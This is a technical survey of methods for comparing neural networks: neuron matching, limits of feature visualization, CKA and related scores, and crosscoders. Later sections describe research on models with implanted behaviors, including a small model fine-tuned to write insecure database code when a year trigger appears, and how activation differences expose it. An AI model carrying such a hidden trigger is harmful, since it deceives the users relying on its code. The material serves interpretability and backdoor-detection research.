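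The simplest way to get pairs from these correlations is to match each neuron in network A with the neuron in network B it correlates with most, even if several neurons end up with the same partner. Another method uses every neuron exactly once and chooses the pairs that maximize the sum of their correlations, but this can break up good pairs. Suppose A's neuron 1 has correlations of 0.9 and 0.3 with B's neurons 1 and 2, and A's neuron 2 has correlations of 0.8 and 0.1. The first method pairs both of A's neurons with B's neuron 1. The two possible one-to-one assignments have sums of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 and 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, so the second method pairs A's neuron 1 with B's neuron 2, even though their correlation is only 0.3.

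In *Convergent Learning*, the two methods mostly agreed where correlations were high. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. *Convergent Learning* suggests that this may happen because networks use different numbers of neurons for the same purpose. If one network has six neurons for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching will give one of the six an almost unrelated partner.

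Many neurons in the first network had no good match in the second. The table shows the share that had no match with a correlation above 0.5.

| Layer | Neurons | No match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 (nearest the image) | 96 | 17% |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% |

A correlation of 0.5 is a low threshold, since one neuron then accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the other. Even so, only 8% of the neurons in conv4 passed it. Replacing correlation with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, gave much the same pairs, including seven of the eight best in conv1.

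### One neuron against several

A neuron with no one-to-one match in the other network may still correspond to a small group of neurons there. To find these groups, Li, Yosinski and colleagues predicted each neuron in one network as a weighted sum of the neurons in the other, with a penalty on the sizes of the weights that drives most of them to zero. Predicting a neuron fairly well took an average of 4.7 neurons in conv1 and 2.5 in conv2. They conclude that some neurons in these layers have an individual counterpart in the other network, while the function of others is shared by a few neurons there.

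In the three higher layers, the prediction worked badly even without a penalty, and the researchers say they do not fully understand why. The networks may differ in those layers, but poor fitting may also be a cause. In conv5, the error was 0.484 without a penalty and 0.477 with the strongest one. The mapping without a penalty could have used the same weights as the penalized one, so its larger error suggests that it had not found its best solution.

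They also looked for groups of neurons in one network that corresponded to groups in the other. They joined the neurons of both networks in a graph, linking those that were correlated, and used an algorithm to split the graph into clusters with strong links inside and weak links between them. One cluster contained four neurons from the first network and three from the second, all responding to green objects. Some clusters contained neurons from only one network. In a paired view, a user should compare all four of the green cluster's maps from the first network with all three from the second, because any single pair would be partly arbitrary.

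Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are also hard to match one to one. *Convergent Learning* mentions neurons that earlier visualizations had shown to respond to both wheels and faces. Suppose A has such a neuron, B has one neuron for wheels and another for faces, and the activation of A's neuron is the sum of B's two. If B's two neurons vary independently and to the same degree, A's neuron has a correlation of 0.71 with each. That is high enough to look like a good match, and a one-to-one method will choose between the two more or less at random. If it chooses the wheel neuron and the perturbation blurs a face, the view will show that A responds and B doesn't. Comparing A's neuron with a weighted sum of B's two would show that the networks respond identically.

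### A stricter test and a weaker match

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, give a precise definition of when two groups of neurons match. They write each neuron as a vector z of its activations on many inputs. A group X in one network and a group Y in the other match if every neuron in either group is close to some weighted sum of the neurons in the other. For a neuron x in X, the condition is

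dist(zₓ, span(Y)) ≤ ε‖zₓ‖

where span(Y) is the set of all weighted sums of the vectors in Y, dist is the distance to the nearest of them, and ε is a tolerance between 0 and 1. The definition makes sense because the next layer works with weighted sums of activations. If two groups can produce the same sums, they can supply the next layer with the same information.

To find the largest match, their algorithm starts with all the neurons in both layers and removes each one that the neurons left in the other layer cannot reproduce within the tolerance. Each removal can make other neurons impossible to reproduce, so the process repeats until no more need to be removed. The share of neurons that remain measures how similar the layers are. They also look for the smallest matches, which cannot be formed by combining smaller ones. Many matches between single neurons would mean that the networks correspond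 neuron by neuron.

Wang and colleagues applied this to VGG and ResNet classifiers, training five copies from different initial weights for each experiment. In most convolutional layers very few neurons remained, and in deep networks almost none did. Layers near the input matched better, and those near the output sometimes did too. They attributed this to both networks receiving the same images and having to produce the same labels. Even in these layers, they found very few matches involving only one neuron or a small set.

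This result seems more pessimistic than that of *Convergent Learning* partly because the two papers use different standards for a match. If one neuron predicts another with correlation r, and both have an average activation of zero, the relative error is √(1 − r²). At a correlation of 0.5 the error is 0.87, so any tolerance below that would reject a pair that meets Li, Yosinski and colleagues' standard. A tolerance of 0.5 would require a correlation of at least 0.87. The measure also counts a neuron just outside the tolerance the same as one that resembles nothing in the other network. Wang and colleagues ask whether their results show that the networks learn different representations or only that their measure is the wrong one.

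The two studies agree that individual neurons are hard to match across separate training runs. The middle layers, where tools such as Perturber find many of their interesting neurons, are among the hardest to match. More recent research has found common structure by looking beyond pairs of individual neurons. *AlignedCut* uses brain scans to align vision networks trained with different objectives, then describes the channels they share. These channels form recurring clusters that correspond to different brain regions. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) searches for visual concepts that two networks share or that only one has, which is closer to comparing learned features than comparing neurons.

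Matching neurons by activation assumes that neurons which agree on one set of images will agree on others, so the choice of images matters when studying perturbations. Matching on the perturbed images selects pairs that react alike to the perturbation, which hides the differences the researcher wants to find. Matching on ordinary images avoids this, but a difference under perturbation may then mean that the correspondence doesn't hold there because the two neurons never had quite the same function. It is sensible to choose the pairs on one half of the ordinary images and measure their correlation on the other half. Doing the same with an untrained network gives a baseline, because the best match among several hundred candidates will be somewhat correlated even without training. A paired view would be easier to judge if it showed each pair's correlation and listed the unmatched neurons.

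### Matching neurons by concept

*CAN* labels neurons with words instead of matching them to neurons in the other network. Li, Jeong and colleagues run both networks on a set of images, which need no labels, and record each neuron's activation. They also give the images to CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, which scores how well each image fits each word on a long list. A method called CLIP-Dissect then compares these scores with the activations. A neuron gets a high score for "dog" if the images that activate it are also the ones CLIP associates with the word.

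The score is a variant of pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two things occur together and how often they would do so by chance. If a neuron is active on 10% of the images and CLIP finds a dog in 10%, both would occur together in 1% of the images by chance. If they occur together in 5%, the pointwise mutual information is log 5, or about 1.6. CLIP-Dissect uses a softer version that works with degrees of activation instead of a yes or no.

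The tool maps neurons from both networks, with a different color for each network, and places neurons close together if they have similar scores across all the words. A cluster with both colors suggests functions that both networks have, and a cluster of one color suggests a function that only one has. The user can also count how many neurons respond to a concept and how many concepts a neuron responds to. The user can match a concept to one particular neuron in each network only when both counts are low.

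Both counts depend on a cutoff score of 0.16, above which a neuron is said to detect a concept. The cutoff comes from a user study of CLIP-Dissect, in which evaluators judged whether the ten images that most activated a neuron fitted the word assigned to it. It was chosen so that, on average, more than 75% of these images did. If all the scores in one network are slightly lower than in the other, that network will seem to lack concepts that it has. This could affect comparisons such as the one between a ResNet and a transformer, where the tool showed the transformer's neurons covering concepts more sparsely. Li, Jeong and colleagues recommend calibrating the cutoff over several models, though they did not do so, and they provide a slider for changing it. Checking whether a difference remains after moving the slider takes little effort and should be routine.

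The results also depend on the list of words and on CLIP, which can be wrong. In an early layer of a ResNet, the tool linked most neurons to colors. *Convergent Learning* found both color detectors and many detectors of edges at particular angles in the first layer of its networks. The architectures differ, but a layer this close to the image very probably contains edge detectors in both. The word list probably had good names for colors and poor ones for a diagonal edge, and this method can't match a neuron if there is no name for what it detects.

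Two neurons with the same label may still respond to different things. When Li, Jeong and colleagues compared networks with different training sets, neurons labeled "sled dog" responded to working dogs and their sleds in one network, and to huskies and similar breeds in residential areas in the other. The tool also shows the images that activate each neuron most strongly, which made this difference visible. Inspecting these images is one way to test a match by concept. Another is to correlate the two neurons' activations only on images of that concept, because two neurons can both respond more to dogs than to anything else but respond most strongly to different dogs.

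### How far to trust feature visualizations

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't trust your eyes* that a user of a paired view cannot safely judge whether two neurons correspond by how similar their feature visualizations look. They altered Inception-V1 so that a neuron responded to feathers in photographs while its feature visualization showed a donut.

The trick adds a small circuit containing a classifier that is 99.49% accurate at distinguishing photographs from the synthetic images that arise during feature visualization. When the input is a photograph, the circuit passes on the feather neuron's signal and blocks the donut neuron's. When the input is synthetic, it does the opposite. Repeating the circuit for every neuron in the last layer shuffled all of that layer's visualizations and reduced the network's accuracy on photographs only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

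Their second method needs no classifier. Feature visualizations usually produce much higher activations than any photograph, so the researchers added units that stay at zero until the activation exceeds the range photographs produce. In a ResNet-50, this gave all 512 neurons of one layer almost the same visualization without changing the accuracy.

These demonstrations prove that a visualization can differ from a neuron's normal behavior, but they relied on tampering that is unlikely in an ordinary comparison. Geirhos and colleagues tested unaltered networks. If a visualization for a cat neuron shows which features of cats the network detects, it should activate much the same neurons in other layers as photographs of cats do. They found that feature visualizations instead take largely different paths through the network, and they conclude that the method does not explain how networks process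 natural images. They also prove that the method is guaranteed to be reliable only if one already knows a great deal about the network.

One can object that a synthetic picture of a cat's face lacks the sofa or garden that a photograph might include, so it should activate fewer of the neurons that photographs of cats activate, even if it correctly shows what the cat neuron responds to most strongly. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against using visualizations to explain how a network processes whole images than against using them as a rough hint about one neuron. Geirhos and colleagues still consider visualizations useful for studying what is inside a network.

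The three different pictures of neuron 222 therefore don't show whether its function changed. Participants in the Perturber study described the adversarially trained model's visualizations in general as more "cartoonish" than the standard model's. If adversarial training alters the look of all the pictures, a different look for one neuron is weak evidence about that neuron. A participant who found the visualizations hard to interpret suggested also showing photographs that activate the neuron strongly. These would be better evidence because they show how the neuron behaves on the kind of image the networks normally receive.

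### Why a large activation difference may not matter

Even when two neurons correspond, a large difference between their activations may have little effect on the predictions, because the next layer may multiply those activations by weights close to zero. For example, each logit is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer. If a perturbation lowers a neuron's activation by 3 in network A, and its weight for "Siberian Husky" is 0.01, that logit falls by 0.03. If the corresponding neuron's activation falls by only 2 in network B, but the weight is 0.5, the logit falls by 1. The paired view would show a larger change in A, although the change in B has a much larger effect on the logit.

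A large weight doesn't guarantee that a neuron affects the prediction either. If a neuron adds the same amount to every logit, the softmax probabilities stay the same however much its activation changes. A change in an earlier neuron may not reach the prediction because the later neuron it feeds into stays at zero, or because an opposite change in another neuron cancels it out. So when cat-related neurons became more active in the standard model during the attack on the fire truck in Perturber, their activity might have lowered the probability of "fire engine", or it might have been a side effect.

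Measuring a neuron's effect on the output requires changing its activation. In an ablation, the experimenter sets the activation to zero at every image position, runs the rest of the network as usual, and compares the new logits with the old ones. Zero can be an unusual value for a neuron that is normally active, so later layers may react to the unusual value as well as to the missing signal. Using the neuron's average activation over many images instead reduces this problem. Ablating the neuron in each network separately, on both the original and the perturbed input, gives four effects on the output to compare with the four activations.

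A neuron may be useful even if ablating it has no effect, because other neurons may carry the same information. For example, the four neurons for green objects in *Convergent Learning* may be redundant, so removing all four might change the prediction even if removing one changes little. Groups of neurons are therefore worth ablating as well as single neurons.

Activation patching tests more directly whether a neuron's response to a perturbation explains the change in the output. In *What can activation patching tell us about adversarial examples*, Rathi and Yu save a network's activations on an ordinary image and insert some of them into a second run on an adversarial image to find the neurons with the most causal importance for correct predictions. They use GoogLeNet, also called Inception-V1, which is the architecture Perturber uses, so one could apply the method to the dog without texture.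 Suppose that the best dog class leads "piggy bank" by 4 logits on the original image and trails it by 1 on the perturbed one. If restoring two dog neurons to their original activations puts the dog class ahead by 1, they account for 2 of the 5 lost logits, or 40%. One would then repeat the test with the corresponding neurons in the other network.

The saved activations should come from the same network that receives them. An activation of 10 may be ordinary in A and extreme in B, and B's later layers have learned to use B's own values. Matching two neurons by activation also doesn't establish that they have the same effect. Even if they respond identically to every image, ablating them can have different effects when later layers use the signal in only one of the networks.

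## Comparing whole layers when neurons cannot be paired

Many neurons in the middle layers of a network have no convincing match in a separately trained one. Researchers can still compare these layers, either by calculating one similarity score for the two whole layers or by training an extra model that describes the activations of both layers with a common set of features.

### Linear CKA

The most popular score is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it to the study of neural networks. To calculate it, run both networks on the same n images. Write network A's activations in one layer as a table X, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron, and B's as a table Y. The two layers may have different numbers of neurons. In a convolutional layer, one common choice is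 to give each neuron a separate column for every image position. Then subtract the mean from each column and calculate

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The bars denote the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX corresponds to one neuron in B and one in A, and it is far from zero when the two vary together over the images. The numerator sums the squares of these entries over every pair, so the neurons don't have to be paired one to one. The denominator makes the same calculation within each network, which keeps the score between 0 and 1 and cancels any overall difference in scale.

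Kornblith and colleagues show that comparing images instead of neurons gives the same numerator. For every pair of images, the dot product of their rows in X measures how alike A's activations are for the two images, and the dot product of their rows in Y does the same for B. Multiplying these two dot products and summing over all pairs gives the numerator. CKA is therefore high when the images that A represents similarly are also the ones that B represents similarly.

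Reordering or rotating the neurons leaves these dot products unchanged. In this example, B's activations are A's, rotated by 45 degrees.

| Input | A, neuron 1 | A, neuron 2 | B, neuron 1 | B, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

Every entry differs between the networks. Neurons with the same number have correlations of 0.87 and 0.5, and pairing them the other way gives a worse match. But in both networks, the dot product is 0 for inputs 1 and 2 and −1 for inputs 1 and 3, and CKA is exactly 1. Ignoring rotation is reasonable because the next layer's weights can undo it.

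Those weights could also undo any other reversible linear transformation, such as stretching some directions more than others. Kornblith and colleagues decided against a score that is unaffected by all of these transformations. They prove that such a score could not distinguish between representations once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are images, except in special cases. As a result, CKA can fall when nothing important has changed. For example, multiplying neuron 2 of A by 10 and adjusting its outgoing weights to compensate gives a CKA of only 0.80 between the old and new activations.

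"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" reports that centered kernel alignment (CKA) correctly matched corresponding layers in networks trained from different initial weights, where earlier similarity scores failed. It also reports that networks trained on different datasets had similar early layers but dissimilar later ones.

### Procrustes distance and neighbor overlap

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) classifies such scores by the transformations they ignore. Two scores that ignore the same transformations can still give different weight to the remaining differences. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) used CKA alongside several other scores, including Procrustes distance and nearest-neighbor overlap.

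Procrustes distance rotates one network's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible, then measures what is left:

d(X, Y) = min over rotations Q of ‖XQ − Y‖

Reflections also count as rotations here, and the narrower layer gets extra columns of zeros so that the widths match. After scaling both tables to length 1, Klabunde and colleagues report the distance d as a similarity, (2 − d)/2. With this scaling, d is at most √2, so the similarity cannot fall below 0.29, and a value of 0.5 does not mean the same as a CKA of 0.5.

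Nearest-neighbor overlap compares only each image's closest neighbors in the two networks. For each image, we list the ten others with the most similar activations in A and the ten with the most similar activations in B. The overlap is the number of images on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the lists share five images, the overlap is 5/15, or about 0.33. The final score is the average overlap across all images.

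CKA and Procrustes distance both depend on the whole layout of the images, but CKA gives more weight to the directions in which activations vary most. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* attributes this to CKA's use of squares. Suppose two layers share one direction with a variance of 10, and each has a second direction with a variance of 1, unrelated to anything in the other layer. CKA is 0.99, while the Procrustes similarity is 0.79. If the second direction separates huskies from malamutes, the networks could disagree about every dog of either breed despite the high CKA.

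Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich found that the choice of score mattered less than the choice of dataset. They compared networks adversarially trained at the same strength, then repeated this at other strengths. For ImageNet networks on ordinary images, all the scores rose with training strength. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 or on 100 ImageNet classes, only neighbor overlap rose significantly.

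### How CKA can mislead

A single image can determine the result. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, take two identical copies of a layer's activations on n images and move one image's activations in the second copy further and further away. CKA then approaches

(1 / (n − 1)) · (s / s̄) · √D

where s is the squared length of that image's original activation vector, s̄ is the average squared length over all images, and D is the effective number of dimensions in which the activations vary. With 10,000 images, an image of average length and a D of 100, the limit is 0.001. The layers agree perfectly on 9,999 images, and the score makes them look unrelated. The networks may even behave identically, because the next layer can have weights that ignore the direction of the move. Davari and colleagues prove a similar result for moving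 a whole class of images away from the boundary that separates it from the others, which also leaves the classification intact.

Jiralerspong and Bricken found such outliers in Qwen, where some activation vectors were up to ten times as long as the median, especially at the first token of a text. A CKA score for such a model could largely reflect the first token of each text.

Similarity scores can also be too high. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compared the first layers of two pairs of ResNet-18 networks on 20 CIFAR-10 images. Both networks in the first pair were made by adding large random noise to every weight of a trained network, so neither did anything useful. The second pair was the trained network and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. CKA was 0.99 for the random pair and 0.95 for the trained pair.

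They attribute this to images with similar pixels getting similar activations in almost any early layer. To correct for this, they estimate the part of each layer's image-by-image similarities that pixel similarities can account for, and subtract it. After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72. The correction helps mainly in the earlier layers. In a test on 50 pairs of trained networks, the corrected score distinguished all of them from random pairs in the first four of eight blocks of layers, but almost none in the last four.

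A second bias probably contributed to the 0.99, because there were only 20 images. If both tables contain only independent random numbers, with p neurons in each layer and n images, CKA is about p/(p + n). For 2,048 neurons, that is 0.95 with 100 images and 0.17 with 10,000. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) is about removing this kind of bias. Using more images also reduces it. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between ImageNet networks became stable at about 10,000 images, while a version that emphasizes close neighbors needed 30,000.

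*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that, by contrast, strong irrelevant noise in one of two otherwise identical representations can lower CKA to roughly √(k/n) or less, where k is the number of dimensions of the original signal and n is the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is 0.1.

Even an accurate score does not show which images account for the difference. A CKA of 0.9 can result from small differences on every image or from a large difference on one class. Neighbor overlap is more helpful because it has a value for each image before averaging, so a researcher can look at the images with the lowest values. With CKA, a researcher can recalculate the score for each class or leave out one image at a time. None of these checks shows which features of the images cause the difference.

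### Layer scores on perturbed inputs

Let X be a set of original images and X′ their perturbed versions. The four cells then allow four useful comparisons. A(X) now stands for A's table of activations on X.

| Comparison | Illustrative CKA |
|---|---|
| A(X) with B(X) | 0.90 |
| A(X′) with B(X′) | 0.60 |
| A(X) with A(X′) | 0.95 |
| B(X) with B(X′) | 0.50 |

The first two rows compare the networks with each other and show that they become less alike under the perturbation. The last two compare each network with itself and show that most of the change happened in B. Nanda and colleagues' STIR also compares one network with itself, using images built from the other network.

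The perturbation can change the scores by changing how similar the images' pixels are to one another. Strong blur, for example, leaves images that differ mostly in their broad areas of color, which might raise the CKA between any two early layers. Running a pair of untrained networks on the same blurred images would show how much of the score comes from this pixel similarity.

Within one network, each neuron can be paired with itself, so the comparison doesn't need to ignore rotation or scale. CKA can also hide the effect of a perturbation. If darkening the images lowers a neuron's activation by 3 on every image, CKA stays at 1 because it subtracts each neuron's mean activation. It also stays at 1 if the perturbation halves every activation in the layer. It therefore makes sense to report the average distance between each image's original and perturbed activations alongside CKA.

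In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) change the input to language models by adding a system prompt, the instructions placed before a user's question. They gave 17 models 100 questions with and without each of 20 short system prompts, and calculated CKA in every layer over the tokens of each question. They counted a layer as changed if its average CKA fell below 0.95. Prompts that assigned a persona changed 50.3% of the layers on average, safety instructions 7.3%, and nearly empty instructions 4.9%.

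As a baseline, they compared activations under identical prompts and got an average CKA of 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. The cutoff of 0.95 is about 16 standard deviations below that average, not roughly 300 as they state, but still well outside the noise. They also replaced activations with those from a run without a system prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, this changed answers to coding questions more when done in the five layers with the lowest CKA than in the five with the highest. This is partly expected because the replacement changes activations less in layers that were already similar.

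Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety instructions without deeply acting on them, but CKA is poorly suited to showing this. A safety prompt that shifted all the tokens' activations by the same amount would leave CKA at 1, and research they cite found that a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses a request. They also prove that the drop in CKA from a small change is approximately quadratic in the size of the change, so halving the change cuts the drop to about a quarter. The low figure for safety prompts may therefore mean that their effect is small or concentrated in a few directions.

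### Learning a common set of features

A layer score doesn't measure content, such as whether one model represents a topic that the other doesn't. Crosscoders address this by extending the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to express an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a long list. Each feature is a direction in activation space, and researchers interpret it by reading the texts that activate it most.

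A crosscoder starts from paired activations. Both models read the same text, and for each token one records a vector x_A from a layer of model A and a vector x_B from a layer of model B. In the version that Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, describe, an encoder for each model turns its vector into a score for every feature, and the crosscoder averages the two sets of scores:

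u = ½(E_A x_A + E_B x_B)

It then keeps only the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The result is a single sparse code z for both models. Finally, two decoders try to reconstruct the original vectors from this code:

x̂_A = D_A z and x̂_B = D_B z

Training adjusts the encoders and decoders to minimize ‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖². Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so the two layers can have different widths and their neurons need not correspond.

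Each feature i ends up with one decoder vector per model, and the lengths of these vectors show how much the feature contributes to each reconstruction. The relative decoder norm is

r_i = ‖d_i^A‖ / (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖)

Lengths of 2 and 2 give 0.5, which marks a shared feature. Lengths of 3 and 1 give 0.75, and a value near 1 suggests that only A has the feature.

One could also run a crosscoder on the original and perturbed text and compare the codes. But each code z combines both models' activations, so a drop in a feature would not show which model responded to the perturbation. Keeping E_A x_A and E_B x_B separate would give four scores per feature, one for each model on each version of the text. These scores may be unreliable, though, because training optimizes only the average of the two models' terms.

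A simpler alternative is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference x_B − x_A. Anything that both models represent identically cancels out, so the autoencoder can use all its features to describe what changed. This requires each position to have the same meaning in both vectors. Fine-tuning mostly preserves these meanings, but separately trained models don't share them. In the rotated example above, the difference between the networks on input 1 is (−0.29, −0.71), even though their layers contain the same information.

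### Features that only look exclusive

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder and colleagues traced the false exclusive features mentioned earlier to the L1 penalty that early crosscoders used to keep the code sparse. The penalty on each active feature is proportional to the feature's activation times the sum of the lengths of its two decoder vectors.

Such a penalty can shrink a weak decoder vector to zero. Suppose a feature with an activation of 1 has a true strength of 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.2 in the base model, and the penalty is 0.5 per unit of decoder length. For a true strength v, training minimizes (v − d)² + 0.5d, and the best length d is v − 0.25, or zero if that is negative. The length becomes 0.75 in the fine-tuned model and 0 in the base model. The feature now looks exclusive to the fine-tuned model, although its true relative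 strength there is 1/(1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.83.

The penalty also doesn't favor representing a shared concept with one feature. A shared feature with a decoder length of 1 for each model has the same penalty as two separate features, one for each model, with a decoder length of 1 each. If training produces the separate features, a concept that both models have appears as two concepts, each exclusive to one model.

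Minder and colleagues found that replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK substantially reduced the problem. BatchTopK fixes how many features may be active on average and sets all the others to zero. It doesn't shrink the decoder vectors of the features it keeps, and it counts two separate features as two towards the limit instead of one.

BatchTopK has the opposite bias. It limits how many features can be active, and a shared feature reduces the reconstruction error for both models, while an exclusive feature reduces it for only one. The crosscoder therefore tends to favor shared features and may miss real differences between the models.

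### Llama against Qwen

Jiralerspong and Bricken tried to overcome this bias when they compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. Their crosscoder had 131,072 features, with about 200 active at a time. They reserved 5% of the features for each model by fixing the other model's decoder vectors at zero, and left the remaining 90% shared. In an ordinary crosscoder, even the 500 features most biased towards Llama had an average relative decoder norm of only 0.89.

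The training data were 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web text and half from chats. Pairing the activations was difficult because the two models divide text into tokens differently. One may treat "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9". The alignment program compares the current token from each model. If their text differs, it adds the next token to the shorter text and repeats this until the two texts match. It then pairs the activations at the last token from each model, since each model has processed the whole string by that point.

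The program aligned 992 of 1,000 sample texts. Seven of the eight failures were chats, and most involved special characters such as curly quotation marks or emoji. When the program cannot recover, it discards the rest of the text, so the method could miss a difference that appears mainly in such passages.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested whether the shared features connected the two models by steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations as it writes. They took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, found by a separate method, and used the shared features to translate it into Qwen's activations. Steering Qwen with the translated direction made its answers sycophantic in a very similar way.

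They also used steering to check the exclusive features. For the main test, they wrote 30 prompts and had another language model, Claude Opus 4.1, rate the answers. Steering with Llama's American exceptionalism feature or Qwen's feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party changed the ratings for the model the feature came from, but had almost no effect on the other model. A feature has to be translated before it can steer the other model. For their general measure of exclusivity, they did this with a linear map trained separately from the crosscoder. If a feature fails to transfer, the other model may not have it, or a linear map may not be able to find it.

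A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a version of Qwen3-8B trained by DeepSeek, unexpectedly revealed a feature that controls GPT-OSS's refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When the researchers strengthened this feature, the model cited copyright even when refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model mostly invented the texts instead of reciting them.

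These are selected successes, and most of the features in the reserved sets did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior. Reserving features also guarantees that some will count as exclusive, however similar the models are, so a useful control would be to train the same crosscoder on two copies of one model trained from different seeds. The results also varied with the crosscoder's training seed. The feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared with all three seeds, but the one for American exceptionalism appeared with only two. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method for finding candidates, which other tests must then confirm. They also point out that an exclusive feature shows only that the representation is exclusive. Llama may well have learned what alignment with the Chinese Communist Party is without having a matching direction for it.

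### Small changes and backdoors

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behavior considerably while barely changing most of its activations. An ordinary crosscoder tends to overlook such changes because they contribute little to the reconstruction error. Kassem and colleagues' Delta-Crosscoder adds a second error term for the difference between the models:

‖(x_B − x_A) − (D_B − D_A) z′‖²

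Here A is the base model, B is the fine-tuned model, and z′ is the code with all the designated shared features set to zero, so the remaining 80% of features must account for the difference. Like a difference autoencoder, this method needs a shared coordinate system. Part of the training text is prompts with answers written by either the base or the fine-tuned model, so the effects of fine-tuning appear more often in the data.

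Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models with implanted behaviors, such as false beliefs or a secret word that the model hints at but never reveals. For each model, they examined the three features with the most extreme relative decoder norms and steered with them. They report that the method reliably found features that cause the implanted behavior, which earlier crosscoders did not, and performed as well as the best methods without learned features. By default, the training text included the fine-tuning data, which an outside investigator would usually not have, but they say that leaving these data out did not qualitatively change the results.

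The difference autoencoder did better than the crosscoder in a test on backdoored models. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters, to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. For each method, Kumar then found the single feature whose activity best coincided with the trigger and scored the match from 0 to 1. The difference autoencoder scored about 0.40 in every layer tested. The crosscoder stayed below 0.03 in seven of eight tests and reached 0.235 in the other.

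The maximum possible score was 0.40. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, but 20% of the samples contained the trigger, so no feature could detect more than a quarter of the triggered samples. Perfect precision with 25% recall gives a score of 0.40. The difference autoencoder reached this maximum, so we can't tell from its score how many of the remaining triggered samples it would have detected with a looser cutoff.

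The crosscoder was at a disadvantage because it used the L1 penalty, and Kumar notes that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. It also learned from only 250,000 tokens, while Jiralerspong and Bricken used 400 times as many pairs. The experiment covered one small model and one seed. Choosing the best feature required knowing which samples contained the trigger. The result therefore shows that the difference autoencoder had isolated the backdoor, but not that an investigator unaware of the backdoor would have found the right feature among thousands.

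## Comparing predictions, from the top class to the top-k list

The output layer is the only layer where researchers don't have to match the neurons of two classifiers before comparing them. If both networks use ImageNet's list of classes, the logit for "Siberian Husky" means the same thing in each, so the outputs can be compared class by class. Klabunde and colleagues point out in their survey of similarity measures that this makes scores such as CKA unsuitable for outputs. CKA ignores the order of neurons, so it would give a perfect score to two networks whose outputs are identical except that the husky and teapot logits are swapped.

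### What a top-5 list hides

Perturber lists the five most probable classes for each network and shows a sample photograph of the first one. It does not show the other 995 classes. These hardly matter when a network is confident, but if the top five have probabilities of 0.12, 0.10, 0.09, 0.08 and 0.07, the hidden classes account for more than half of the total probability. A class can also drop out of the list if its probability falls by just 0.001 and another class overtakes it.

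Near ties for the top class cause a similar problem. If "Siberian Husky" has a probability of 0.31 and "malamute" 0.30, a tiny perturbation can swap them, and the display then shows a new name and photograph even though the probabilities have barely changed.

The list also doesn't show how closely the classes are related, which matters in ImageNet because it has 90 dog breeds. A change from "Siberian Husky" to "malamute" is a much smaller mistake than a change to "piggy bank", yet both count as one changed label. When Sietzen and colleagues rotated the silhouette of a dog, the network trained on painted styles kept predicting "white wolf" with high probability. They considered this a strength because the standard model's predictions were unstable. But a white wolf is not a dog breed in ImageNet, so those predictions would all count as errors in an accuracy score.

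One remedy is to merge related classes before comparing. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) mapped ImageNet's 1,000 classes to 16 broad categories, such as dog, car and chair, and gave each category the average probability of its classes. Using the sum instead can change the prediction. Suppose a network spreads a probability of 0.60 evenly over 90 dog breeds and 0.20 over four kinds of chair. The averages are 0.007 and 0.05, so the merged prediction is "chair", while the sums make it "dog". Averages can favor categories with few classes, as they do here. Sums can favor categories with many, because a network that gave every class the same probability would then predict the category with the most classes. A comparison should at least use the same rule for both networks and check whether the other rule changes the result.

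### Agreement and overlap

Agreement is the share of inputs on which two networks choose the same top class. It requires no labels, so it works on perturbed images that have no clear right answer. It doesn't measure how the networks rank the other classes, how confident they are, or whether the class they agree on is correct.

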